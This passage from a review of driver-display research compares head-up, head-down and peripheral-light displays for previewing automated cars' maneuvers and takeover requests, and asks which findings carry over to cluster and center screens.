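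In an earlier simulator experiment by Feierle and colleagues, published in 2019, thirty people supervised a car in a city, once with an augmented-reality head-up display and once with a conventional one. They trusted the car more and reported less workload with augmented reality, and their gaze behavior differed, but they rated the two displays as equally usable. Since the experiment had no head-down condition, it is better evidence about matching graphics to the road than about looking down.

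Schömig, Wiedemann and colleagues (2018), in *An Augmented Reality Display for Conditionally Automated Driving*, studied augmented reality for Level 3 cars. In general, an experiment that adds augmented reality to an existing cluster display can test whether a second display is worth having, but not whether the windshield is the better place for a single preview, because drivers with both displays have more information and two places to find it.

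*Your Interface, Your Control* (2025) compared the two positions more directly, but with takeover requests instead of previews. People busy with another task reacted faster when the request appeared head-up than when it appeared head-down. In complex surroundings, however, reactions were slightly slower head-up.

### Lights at the edge of vision

A light that drivers can notice without looking at it might do the work of a sound. *Visualizing Driving Maneuvers Through Peripheral Displays* (2025) compared three ways of showing a car's movements to 34 people in a laboratory. They sat in a stationary frame the size of a Volkswagen van and used a joystick to match the speed and steering of a recorded drive. The information came from one of these sources:

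- **Conventional screens.** Video from the front of the car, with arrows for the current maneuver, played on 13-inch screens between the seats.
- **Light strips.** Stripes of light moved along the sides of the frame to show speed. Their color and pulsing showed steering.
- **Light panels.** Colored dots flowed across the ceiling, sides and floor.

On half of the runs, participants also solved arithmetic problems on a tablet in front of them. In the table, an error of 1 equals the distance from the joystick's center to its edge.

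| Display | Average joystick error | Problems solved in 5.5 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| None | Not applicable | 160 |
| Conventional screens | 0.355 | 120 |
| Light strips | 0.299 | 141 |
| Light panels | 0.315 | 144 |

People's arithmetic scores fell by a quarter with conventional screens, compared with 10 to 12 percent with the lights. People also followed the car's movements more accurately with the lights. The strips and panels did not differ significantly from each other.

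The lights showed what the car was doing at that moment, not what it would do next. The participants were passengers with no road to watch, and some found the lights confusing without real motion. They looked at the tablet only 80 to 86 percent of the time when the lights were on, so they did not rely entirely on peripheral vision.

A strip of light is also too crude to show a path around a van, but it could alert the driver to a new arrow on the cluster and show which side of the car to check. In the experiment by van den Beukel and colleagues, drivers noticed silent lights around the windows about twice as often as icons behind the steering wheel. Designers would need to choose the color carefully, because the laboratory lights turned red in sharp turns, and drivers could mistake that for an alarm.

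### Which head-up findings apply to clusters and center screens

Findings about what a preview should contain are the most likely to apply to screens below the windshield, because they concern what drivers learn once they have looked. Toyota's constantly visible pointers would probably still work better than occasional arrows on a cluster, but drivers might benefit less from them if they had to look down.

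The traffic diagram in the Toronto study is a more promising candidate for a cluster than a path laid on the road. It sat in a corner of the windshield and was not aligned with the traffic, so drivers already had to look at it and match it to the scene. They would probably see it less often on a cluster, but could use it the same way.

Reaction times and detection rates measured with augmented reality do not apply to displays below the windshield. Swain and colleagues used photographs in which the planned path already lay across the pedestrian or the empty lane, so participants did not have to match a separate preview to the road. A driver using a cluster would have to do that while the car was moving.

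It is also doubtful that effects on trust carry over from the windshield to lower screens. Someone watching a simulated ride is unlikely to miss a path in the middle of the windshield, but a driver supervising the car can easily miss one on the center screen. If a head-up path raises trust and the same path on a center screen does not, the reason may be that drivers didn't see it.

The cause of a disappointing head-up result determines whether it also applies to a cluster. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, showing a path on the road did not clearly lead to more takeovers. If drivers saw the path but failed to act on it, a smaller drawing that they must look down to see is unlikely to do better. If the graphics hid or cluttered the road, a cluster might do better because it leaves the view through the windshield clear.
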